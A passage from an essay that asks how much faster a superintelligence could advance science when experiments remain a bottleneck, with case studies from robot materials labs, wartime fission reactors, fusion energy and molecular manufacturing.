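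Few of these studies compared the program with people, who don't choose at random either. In a search for the best value of a single temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten. In another study, 50 expert chemists and a program each tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable variables, choosing from a set of experiments whose results had already been recorded. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use knowledge of chemistry that the program lacked. The program was ahead by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

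A superintelligence would have the chemists' knowledge and could keep experimenting as persistently as the program. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed. When Gongora's group gave its program the results of computer simulations before it started, the program needed a tenth as many physical tests, according to Adesiji and colleagues. It still needed some because simulation can't predict every aspect of how a structure behaves under load, as *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* explains.

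These are among the first measured values for *r*, the factor by which better thinking cuts the time spent on tests. In the earlier example, half the project is thinking, and the mind runs at 10,000 times human speed. If tests run one at a time and *r* is 1.3, as in the temperature search, the project goes 2.6 times faster. If *r* is six, it goes 12 times faster. If simulation then cuts test time by another factor of ten, it goes about 120 times faster.

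The last figure is optimistic because nobody has shown that the two savings multiply. These programs also only adjusted variables that people had chosen, so the savings don't apply to finding out which variables matter.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. According to Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, the vast majority were variations on known structures, with one element swapped for a similar one.

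The A-Lab tested whether such crystals could be made. Its team chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and checked them against DeepMind's predictions. The original paper, published in *Nature* in November 2023 with the phrase "novel materials" in its title, reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

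Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 of the A-Lab's materials and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and the rest were already known.

The most common problem was disorder. In the calculations, each kind of atom had its own regular places in the crystal. In real crystals, similar atoms often share the same places at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. Leeman and colleagues think that two thirds of the supposedly new materials were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar X-ray patterns. The A-Lab's program checked whether the pattern fitted the target material, but a chemist would also have checked whether a known compound fitted it just as well.

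About two years later, Szymanski and colleagues published a correction in *Nature*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper now reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and has "inorganic materials" in its title.

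In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' main point about novelty. They count a partly disordered version of a target material as a success, so the correction doesn't fully settle whether the A-Lab made its targets.

The robots made powders quickly without help, but only six of the 36 successes depended on learning from failed attempts. The other 30 came from recipes that a program had based on published ones for similar compounds. The A-Lab did avoid some tests by detecting when a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate compounds as an old one, which in some cases ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes.

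Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. The A-Lab heated each sample for only four hours, which is one reason it could test so many. When the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

At about two successes a day, one A-Lab would need about 3,000 years to make 2.2 million crystals, and a thousand A-Labs would need about three. Most of the crystals are probably not worth making, because a stable crystal isn't necessarily useful. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials science, reports that researchers had made only several hundred of the millions of predicted structures.

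### Robot laboratories in 2026

By June 2026 the A-Lab was running its research loop roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). If every experiment in the half-thinking project ran that fast, the project would finish nearly 200 times faster. But the figure of 100 is a rough one for one laboratory and one kind of work, and nobody seems to have timed the A-Lab against a human team with the same goal. People still decide what the A-Lab should look for. When a rack jams at night, the laboratory messages a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

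Other laboratories have worked with harder materials and automated more of the reasoning. The A-Lab of 2023 worked in open air, so it could make only compounds that air doesn't damage. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a language model working in a robot laboratory for air-sensitive lithium compounds.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) in Japan had language models run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The models wrote down hypotheses about how temperature affects the film, then tested conditions that should fail as well as conditions that should work. The experiments showed that crystals start to form abruptly above a threshold temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. Testing for failure is a good way to avoid the A-Lab's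 early mistake of looking only for agreement with its target, although temperature is an easy variable to start with.

Running a laboratory takes more than knowing the literature. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent at the laboratory work. We would expect this if much of that competence is tacit. Practical problems also arise in automated laboratories such as the A-Lab, whose engineers had to fit one machine with a fake finger so that the robots could press its start button.

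Turning a newly discovered material into a commercial product also takes a long time, typically 10 to 20 years according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). If a product takes 15 years in all and finding the material takes three of them, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Much of the remaining time goes to testing, building factories and persuading customers, though an AI that made materials for its own use could skip the last of these.

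### The scarcity inversion

If reasoning becomes abundant while experiments stay expensive, laboratories will have far more good proposals than they can test. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this the scarcity inversion. Today, expert time is scarce and institutions ration it. After the inversion, what would be scarce is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, validation of results, and the authority to act on them.

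DeBardeleben gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme can afford to make six and has instrument time for only two, so proposing another 10,000 compositions would hardly help.

DeBardeleben objects that selection and validation also consist largely of reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. Suppose that two of the 40 materials in the example would work. If the programme picks two at random, it has about a 10% chance of including at least one that works. If better simulations produced a list on which 20 of the 40 would work, the chance would be 76%, with no extra time on the instruments.

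DeBardeleben replies that some tasks need things reasoning can't supply, such as measurements nobody has made or public authority, which only an institution can provide. The need for public authority limits human science more than it would limit an AI with its own laboratory. DeBardeleben is right about measurements, but models can sometimes predict one well enough that nobody needs to make it, as AlphaFold 2 did for many protein structures. Even so, it may take an experiment to find out whether the existing data are good enough for such a prediction.

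Better selection can also fail if the same error in the simulations makes all 40 materials look good. Testing the best two would then waste the instruments' time. DeBardeleben therefore suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the whole programme. This makes sense for a superintelligence too, unless it has another way to check its simulations.

### Which sciences resist automation?

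DeBardeleben expects closed-loop laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised. Powders and thin films fit this description well. Standardisation is harder in sciences that depend on unique observations, fieldwork or large facilities.

Some observations cannot be repeated on demand. In 1987 light and neutrinos arrived from the nearest supernova that astronomers had seen in almost four centuries, and detectors around the world caught about two dozen of the neutrinos. Physicists have been re-analysing the data ever since. A faster mind might learn more from the same data, but it would have to wait for another nearby supernova to collect more.

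Research that depends on large facilities is also slow, because telescopes and particle accelerators have full schedules and a new one can take a decade or more to build, as can a large fusion machine. Better planning can get more out of each hour of observation, but some questions can't be answered until a bigger machine is built.

Slow processes are the hardest to judge, because some of them can be hurried. Many chemical reactions go faster when heated, by a factor of

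speed-up = *e*^[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

where *E* is the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin. Heating a solar panel from 25 °C to 85 °C speeds up a reaction with a barrier of 0.7 eV about 96 times, so the usual 1,000-hour oven test would do as much damage as 11 years at 25 °C. But if the barrier is 0.35 eV, the speed-up is only about ten, and the same test covers little more than a year.

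Engineers can measure the energy barrier by baking panels at several temperatures and comparing how fast they fail. This works if the same reaction does most of the damage at every temperature. If two reactions compete, the one with the higher barrier may ruin the panel in the oven, even though the other would have ruined it outdoors. A good chemist might suspect this and look for early traces of the lower-barrier reaction in a cooler panel. Drug trials offer less room for this kind of shortcut, because researchers can't safely heat patients to speed up the results.

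## Fission and fusion: from known physics to a working energy source

Atomic nuclei release energy when heavy ones split (fission) or light ones join (fusion). Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, and two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. Engineers had an industrial fission reactor running less than six years later, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant.

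### From barium to a chain reaction

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium's. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. The pieces together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus. The missing mass is released as about 200 million electron volts of energy, according to Einstein's *E* = *mc*², while burning a carbon atom releases about four electron volts.

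Better thinking could probably have led to the discovery of fission about four years sooner. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) explains that Enrico Fermi split uranium in Rome in 1934 but thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium. That same year, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed it up. A reasoner who took her idea seriously would have looked for elements like barium.

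A chain reaction also needs each fission to cause at least one more. Theory could not predict how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off, so Fermi and Leo Szilard, both by then at Columbia University, led separate experiments to measure the number. They started in early 1939 and published in April. The modern figure is about 2.4 neutrons per fission.

That leaves few neutrons to spare. Only one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. The rest are nearly all uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons that have only partly slowed down. Fermi and Szilard proposed spacing lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Most neutrons would then slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238.

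The reproduction factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. For a very large reactor it is a product of four terms:

*k* = (new neutrons per slow neutron caught by uranium) × (bonus from fast fissions) × (share that survive slowing down) × (share of slow neutrons that uranium catches)

For natural uranium in graphite, typical values give *k* = 1.33 × 1.03 × 0.88 × 0.89 = 1.07. If impurities in the graphite absorb more neutrons and cut the last factor to 0.82, *k* drops to 0.99 and no reactor of any size will work. The formula shows which factors matter, but in 1940 people had to measure their values.

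They could do this safely with piles too small to sustain a reaction. If a source feeds neutrons into such a pile,

total neutrons = source neutrons / (1 − *k*)

where *k* now also allows for neutrons that leak out. As the pile grows, *k* approaches 1 and the count shoots up. One divided by the count therefore falls towards zero, and a physicist can extend the curve to find the size at which it gets there. Fermi's group, which had moved to Chicago, tested thirty small piles. Days before the full one was complete, he could predict almost to the brick when it would sustain itself. It did so on 2 December 1942.

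The pile, Chicago Pile-1, contained 380 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and six tons of uranium metal, and cost an estimated $2.7 million, according to Argonne National Laboratory. That is roughly $50 million in today's money. Sufficiently pure uranium metal was not available in quantity until the month before the test.

The first working pile came four years after Hahn's discovery. The first neutron measurements took about two months of that time, and the work with test piles took about 16 months. For much of the rest, the research had almost no funding. The American government's first grant, in 1940, was $6,000. With unlimited money and instant thought, the pile might have taken about two years instead of four, if industry could have supplied the graphite.

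### The German graphite measurement

Germany also wanted a reactor, but its army rejected graphite in February 1942. The physicists concentrated on heavy water, an excellent but extremely scarce moderator made with heavy hydrogen. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, blamed the rejection of graphite on a faulty measurement by Walther Bothe. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the original reports and disputes his account.

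Physicists express how readily a nucleus catches neutrons as a target area, in millibarns. Heisenberg had estimated 3 millibarns for carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen put a neutron source in a sphere of the purest graphite that Siemens made in bulk, and measured how far the neutrons spread. The absorption follows from

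absorption = 1 / (3 *N*² *S L*²)

where *N* is the number of carbon nuclei in a given volume, *S* is how readily they deflect neutrons, and *L* is the typical distance a neutron gets from where it slowed down to where something absorbs it. They found *L* to be 36 centimetres, which gave 9.2 millibarns. To subtract the effect of impurities, they burned some of the graphite and measured the ash. It accounted for only 1.7 millibarns and left 7.5 for the carbon, too close to Höcker's limit to be useful.

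The subtraction missed most of the boron, much of which escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so the seven boron atoms per million in Siemens's graphite absorbed more neutrons than all the carbon did. Bothe had good reasons not to expect the loss of boron. A colleague had found none in a sample of similar graphite, and anything that survived a 2,400 °C furnace seemed likely to survive a 700 °C fire. Chemists did not fully explain the loss until the 1950s.

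Fermi encountered the same puzzle that month, when the ash of his graphite absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its boron should have. Szilard guessed that the boron was escaping in the fumes, but a physicist at the manufacturer, National Carbon, rejected the idea for much the same reason as Bothe. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron directly a few months later. Bothe apparently never learned of this result, because the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them.

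A reasoner with both German reports could have corrected the mistake without another experiment. Park and colleagues calculate that Hanle's boron figure, together with a better value for *S* that Bothe used in 1944, would have given 5.0 millibarns for carbon, well under the limit and close to the value the Americans used. Even without Hanle's report, a careful reasoner could have noticed that the conclusion assumed the ash contained all the impurities, and looked for a test that did not rely on that assumption. Hanle had found one by March 1942, when he identified a sugar with almost no boron that could have supplied pure carbon for comparison.

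But knowing the right number would not have made the graphite purer. Park and colleagues used modern data to recalculate the absorption of each wartime graphite.

| Material | Absorption in millibarns |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| National Carbon's purified graphite, late 1942 | 4.1 |
| Speer graphite, 1942 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary National Carbon graphite | 5.5 |
| Siemens graphite | 7.7 |

The Americans owed much of their success to unusually pure coke, which Speer, a small company in Pennsylvania, had found at a nearby oil company. In May 1942 a test pile of Speer graphite reached a *k* of 0.995, and National Carbon then used hotter furnaces to remove more of the other impurities. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. According to the army's report, the carbon contained boron, but making it purer was practically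 impossible. Park and colleagues therefore consider the decision rational.

They are probably right, given what Germany had in 1942. But flushing hot graphite with chlorine gas also removes boron, though nobody invented this process until 1947. A mind that had identified boron as the main obstacle in 1941 could have started looking for such a process at once. It would have needed some chemistry experiments and a factory, but not Pennsylvania's oil.

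### Hanford's spare tubes

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, authorised the chemical company DuPont to design a full-scale plant at Hanford, in Washington State, the day before the Chicago pile worked. The plant cost $350 million. DuPont designed its first reactor, B Reactor, for 250 million watts, more than a million times the power of Chicago Pile-1, according to the Nuclear Museum. A smaller pilot reactor ran in Tennessee, but there was no time to build another. Construction began in October 1943 and fuel was loaded on 13 September 1944, according to Hanford Site's *B Reactor*.

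Within hours of reaching substantial power, the reactor began to fade, and then it stopped. Later it started up again, only to fade once more. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as other fission products decay. It absorbs slow neutrons more than 3,000 times as strongly as boron. In steady running,

share of neutrons lost to xenon = *M* × *P* / (*P* + *P*₀)

where *P* is the intensity of neutrons in the reactor, *M* is the largest possible loss, and *P*₀ is the intensity at which a xenon atom is as likely to catch a neutron as to decay by itself. A reactor running at *P*₀ loses half of *M*. One running at a millionth of that intensity loses only a millionth of *M*, so the Chicago pile could not have revealed the problem.

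The physicists worked out the cause within days because the reactor's recovery matched a half-life of about nine hours, which fitted xenon-135. They already knew that some fission products absorb neutrons, but they could not have predicted from theory that xenon-135 would absorb so many, and physicists still have to measure such values.

DuPont's engineers had already provided the remedy. The physicists' design called for about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built 2,004, which some scientists complained was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits the engineer George Graves, who insisted on spare capacity in case the physicists had missed anything. A letter in Physics Today instead credits his colleague Hood Worthington and calls a margin of one third normal practice in chemical engineering. Workers loaded uranium into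 the extra tubes, and the reactor stabilized with about 1,950 in use. It reached full power in February 1945.

Unlike the switch on the first GPS test satellite, the spare tubes didn't require anyone to foresee what might go wrong, because extra uranium makes up for lost neutrons whatever absorbs them. A superintelligence could likewise add a margin wherever it knows which quantity might run short, even if it doesn't know why. But somebody still has to choose how large the margin should be, and Hanford needed nearly all of its margin. A somewhat stronger neutron poison would have kept the reactor from running at the planned power.

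### What a fusion plasma must do

Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus even in a pile of bricks at room temperature. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires heating the fuel to many millions of degrees. At such temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms, and the gas becomes a plasma. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electron volts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million.

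In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful plasma would need. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces his calculation, which his employers kept secret until 1957. Fusing deuterium and tritium produces neutrons, which escape, and helium nuclei, which can stay and heat the plasma. The plasma also loses energy as X-rays. Both the heating and this loss rise with the square of the density, so whether the heating exceeds the loss depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million °C, the plasma radiates more energy than it gains.

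A real plasma also leaks heat. If *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, *T* the temperature in energy units and *τ* the time in which heat leaks away, the plasma loses 3*nT*/*τ*. The helium supplies ¼*n*²*RE*, where *R* is the measured rate at which nuclei fuse at that temperature and *E* is 3.5 million electron volts. Ignoring the X-rays, the plasma can heat itself if

*nτ* ≥ 12*T* / (*RE*)

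At 170 million °C this requires *nτ* to be about 2 × 10²⁰. One way to reach this value is with a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a very thin plasma. At a typical density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the plasma has to keep its heat for about two seconds. The other main way is to crush a pellet of fuel with lasers, making it so dense that it needs to hold together for less than a billionth of a second.

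Physicists could derive all this in the 1950s because they had already measured fusion rates with small accelerators and had a standard formula for the X-rays. Like the Shockley–Queisser limit for solar cells, the result gives a target but no way of reaching it. Lawson did not calculate how fast a real plasma would leak.

Stopping heat from leaking out of the plasma turned out to be the hard part. Plasma is turbulent, and the swirls that carry heat out range from less than a millimetre to the width of the machine. The equations of motion had been known since the nineteenth century, but nobody could solve them in enough detail. In 1982 experimenters discovered that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better when heated strongly enough. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that physicists at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, have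 only now produced a model that reliably predicts how much heating this takes. Until then, designers mostly used formulas fitted to data from earlier machines.

The surprise was worse for laser fusion, which took about two million joules when it finally worked. Its pioneer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, John Nuckolls, predicted some sixty years ago that a laser pulse of about 1,000 joules would be enough. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that Nuckolls had a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation to work with.

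### Energy in and energy out

Fusion gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles figures for JET, a large tokamak in England, now closed, and for Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF). A list from the Polish institute IFPiLM adds other NIF shots. JET's energy inputs are calculated from its gain.

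| Machine and date | Energy in | Energy out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 2021 | about 180 MJ | 59 MJ | 0.33 |
| JET, 2023 | about 190 MJ | 69 MJ | 0.37 |
| NIF, December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
| NIF, February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| NIF, February 2025 | 2.05 MJ | 5.0 MJ | 2.4 |
| NIF, April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

JET reached its best gain, about two thirds, in 1997, and its last campaigns aimed for long pulses. NIF was the first machine to get more energy out than it put into the fuel. But its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot produced heat equal to less than 3% of the electricity used. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical power plant would need a gain of at least about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers.

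The 2025 record still stood in March 2026. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) has lowered NIF's maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn optics. It plans to raise the maximum to 2.6 megajoules, which could produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion heated a plasma to about 12 million °C, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). This was a first for its type of machine, but the temperature was only about a quarter of the minimum Lawson calculated.

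The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC. Shankland (2026) writes on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC should be the second machine with a gain above one. The company has raised another $1 billion towards a commercial power plant called ARC (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*), and has published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics. Investors evidently think the remaining risk is acceptable, but SPARC has not yet tested the physics.

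AI has helped most clearly with controlling the plasma, where thinking speed matters directly because a plasma can become unstable faster than a person can react. In 2022, DeepMind and EPFL showed that a neural network trained in a simulator could control the 19 magnetic coils of EPFL's tokamak. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it.

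AI also helps with design. Before NIF's successful shot in 2022, a statistical model trained on simulations and earlier shots predicted a 74% chance of success. A newer Livermore system starts from a hand-drawn sketch of a fuel capsule and a request in plain English. In one demonstration, it wrote the input for a physics simulation, ran thousands of variations on a supercomputer and produced a new design. This could greatly shorten the design work, but every design still has to wait for time on the laser.

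### Fusion in a day?

Kelly wrote on The Technium that no super AI could think about past experiments and then produce working fusion in a day. This is true, if only because nobody could build the machine in a day. But an AI might be able to finish a good design in that time. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do 27 years of thinking in a day, and it would start with seventy years of measurements.

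Fusion is also a better subject for pure thought than ageing, Kelly's other example. The laws that govern a plasma are well established, and the difficulty is calculating what follows from them. Since EPFL's physicists predicted the heating threshold in 2026, a faster mind with the same equations and enough computing power could presumably have done it much earlier.

But NIF's results also depend heavily on things that aren't in the design. The April 2025 shot used the same design as the February shot and almost the same laser energy, but released 72% more energy. The laboratory credits a better-made capsule and better delivery of the laser pulse. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), improvements in capsule quality, computer models, measuring instruments and laser energy all contributed to NIF's progress after its first attempts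 in 2011–12. A designer can calculate how much damage a given flaw will do, but someone has to inspect the capsule to find the flaws.

A fusion power plant raises further questions that take time to answer. Its neutrons, which are far more energetic than most in a fission reactor, will gradually damage the walls, and nobody has a neutron source strong enough to test materials at the full dose. The plant must also make its own tritium from lithium, because a large plant would use more tritium in a year than the world's civilian stock.

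An AI could, to some extent, do what DuPont did and allow a large margin, since bigger tokamaks hold their heat longer and stronger magnets squeeze the plasma harder. Other things being equal, doubling the magnetic field gives 16 times the fusion power from the same volume. But a margin costs far more here than at Hanford. Doubling every dimension of a tokamak takes about eight times as much material. SPARC's strong magnets use a kind of superconductor that experimenters discovered in the 1980s, to the surprise of theorists. Manufacturers then took decades to learn to make it in long tapes.

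Limited funding also explains part of the delay. In 1976, American government planners estimated that a demonstration power plant could run by about 1990 with a maximum effort, but might never be built if budgets stayed level. Budgets later fell well short of the faster plans, so their schedules were never tested. The planners were probably too optimistic, because they did not yet know how turbulent plasmas behave.

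Construction also takes years. Work on building ITER, an international tokamak in France, began in 2010, and under its 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034. Some of that time is spent coordinating parts and decisions among dozens of countries, which an AI working alone could avoid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a single company, began building SPARC, a much smaller machine, only in 2021.

NIF took about 12 years to build, from 1997 to 2009, and then 13 years of experiments to reach a gain above one. In robot laboratories, the median saving from choosing experiments well is a sixfold cut in the number needed. If an AI had achieved the same cut at NIF, and the experiments had taken a sixth of the time, the project would have lasted about 14 years instead of 25. Construction would have taken 12 of those 14 years, so building faster would then have helped much more than choosing experiments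 even better.

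## Molecular manufacturing: a technology designed on paper

Molecular manufacturing means building objects by putting molecules in chosen places, using machines not much larger than the molecules. Writers often name it as something a superintelligence would invent. Until very recently, nearly everything anyone knew about it came from calculations, whereas fusion researchers have seventy years of experiments to learn from.

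### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper and made it famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986). His technical argument is in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and choose conditions in which most collisions give the product they want. Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule on the end of a tiny arm and pressing it against the exact spot where it should bond. He called this mechanosynthesis. His later designs put millions of these arms in a desktop factory, where conveyors carry small parts to be joined into larger ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a version that would turn electricity and simple gases such as propane into objects made of diamond-like carbon.

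An obvious worry is that heat makes small things shake. Physicists can calculate by how much:

typical position error = √(*kT* / stiffness)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times floppier would wander by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the whole bond. This is why Drexler wanted to build with stiff materials.

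Small machines can also work very fast. If an arm shrinks to a millionth of its length, it can swing a million times as often. Drexler expected each arm to carry out about a million reactions a second. A machine of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second could build a copy of itself in 17 minutes. If every copy did the same, together they would weigh a kilogram after 56 doublings, or about 16 hours, as long as they had enough material, energy and cooling.

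Drexler did not work out in detail how to build the first factory, which would need parts that only such a factory could make. He suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in water, such as proteins, and using them to build stiffer machines that could build better ones. In the story that Kelly mocked in his essay on thinkism, an AI takes the same route by ordering proteins that assemble into a tiny machine. A fast mind could design every generation of machines in an afternoon, but it would still have to get each generation working before using it to build the next.

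### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley thought a machine would need many fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He thought these fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms they held would stick to them.

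Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only needs to position the molecule, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that if an arm produced the wrong reaction, its designer could change the position, the molecules or the product. Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

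Drexler had the better argument about fingers. Zhong, Ihle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* that a flat surface can do part of the fingers' job by keeping molecules aligned. Smalley's point about the list was stronger, because chemists can only find out how long it is by trying reactions.

Defenders of molecular manufacturing often point to living cells. Molecular machines are central to almost every biological process (Kay and Leigh, 2015, *Rise of the Molecular Machines*), and a bacterium can copy itself in about 20 minutes, so molecular machinery can reproduce. But cells rely on water and on the random motion that Drexler wanted to eliminate, so they are much weaker evidence that stiff machines would work in a vacuum. An AI might not need stiff machines for everything. Algae, for example,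 already build new solar collectors from air, water and a few minerals, although they capture only a few percent of the sunlight.

### Ten months on diamond

In the early 2000s, the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build Drexler's factory out of diamond. They planned to demonstrate single reactions, then programmable assembly, then many arms working in parallel, all by 2023, and to have factories on sale by 2030.

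titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) examines how far they got. All of the project's listed publications that titotal found were theoretical. One simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The difficulty was getting the tool to let go, since pulling it away tended to take the carbon with it. With germanium atoms in the tip, the placement failed four times out of five. A later simulation by the project found that the same tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two such tools would stick together if they touched.

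Only one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. After ten months it had a few blurry images of diamond and gave up on the material. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group switched to silicon and did much better.

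titotal concluded that diamond nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

In the discussion below the review, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how fast human research moves. He gave about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory but only about 5% that it would be made of diamond, because so many other materials might work. titotal also thought it very likely that something more impressive than bacteria could copy itself, but expected experiments to slow the AIs down. An automated laboratory could speed up the experiments, but titotal thought building one would take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought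 it might take less than a year, and both called their numbers guesses.

### Carbon on silicon

Part of titotal's verdict is now out of date. Nanofactory Corporation had been working on the problem since at least 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Wang, an early investor, describes it as extremely secretive in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*. That secrecy helps explain why titotal found almost nothing in the literature after 2013.

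In May 2026 the company's researchers, including Freitas and Merkle, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps atoms by measuring a tiny electric current between a surface and a probe. Normally the probe is sharp and the surface is flat, but the researchers stood tall molecules on the surface and held a flat-topped silicon chip above them. Each molecule is a tool carrying two carbon atoms. The microscope lowers the chip onto a tool until the carbon bonds to the chip. When it pulls the chip away, the carbon separates from the tool and stays on the chip.

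They made an X from nine pairs. They also built two short chains side by side, in four steps:

| Step | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one pair | 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps.

The tool built on earlier theoretical work. It is a cage of carbon atoms with a germanium atom in it, much like the one in the earlier simulations. But theory alone could not have shown whether it would work. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds were 5.20 electron volts on the tool's side and 5.14 on the chip's. These values suggest, if anything, that the carbon should stay on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the chip.

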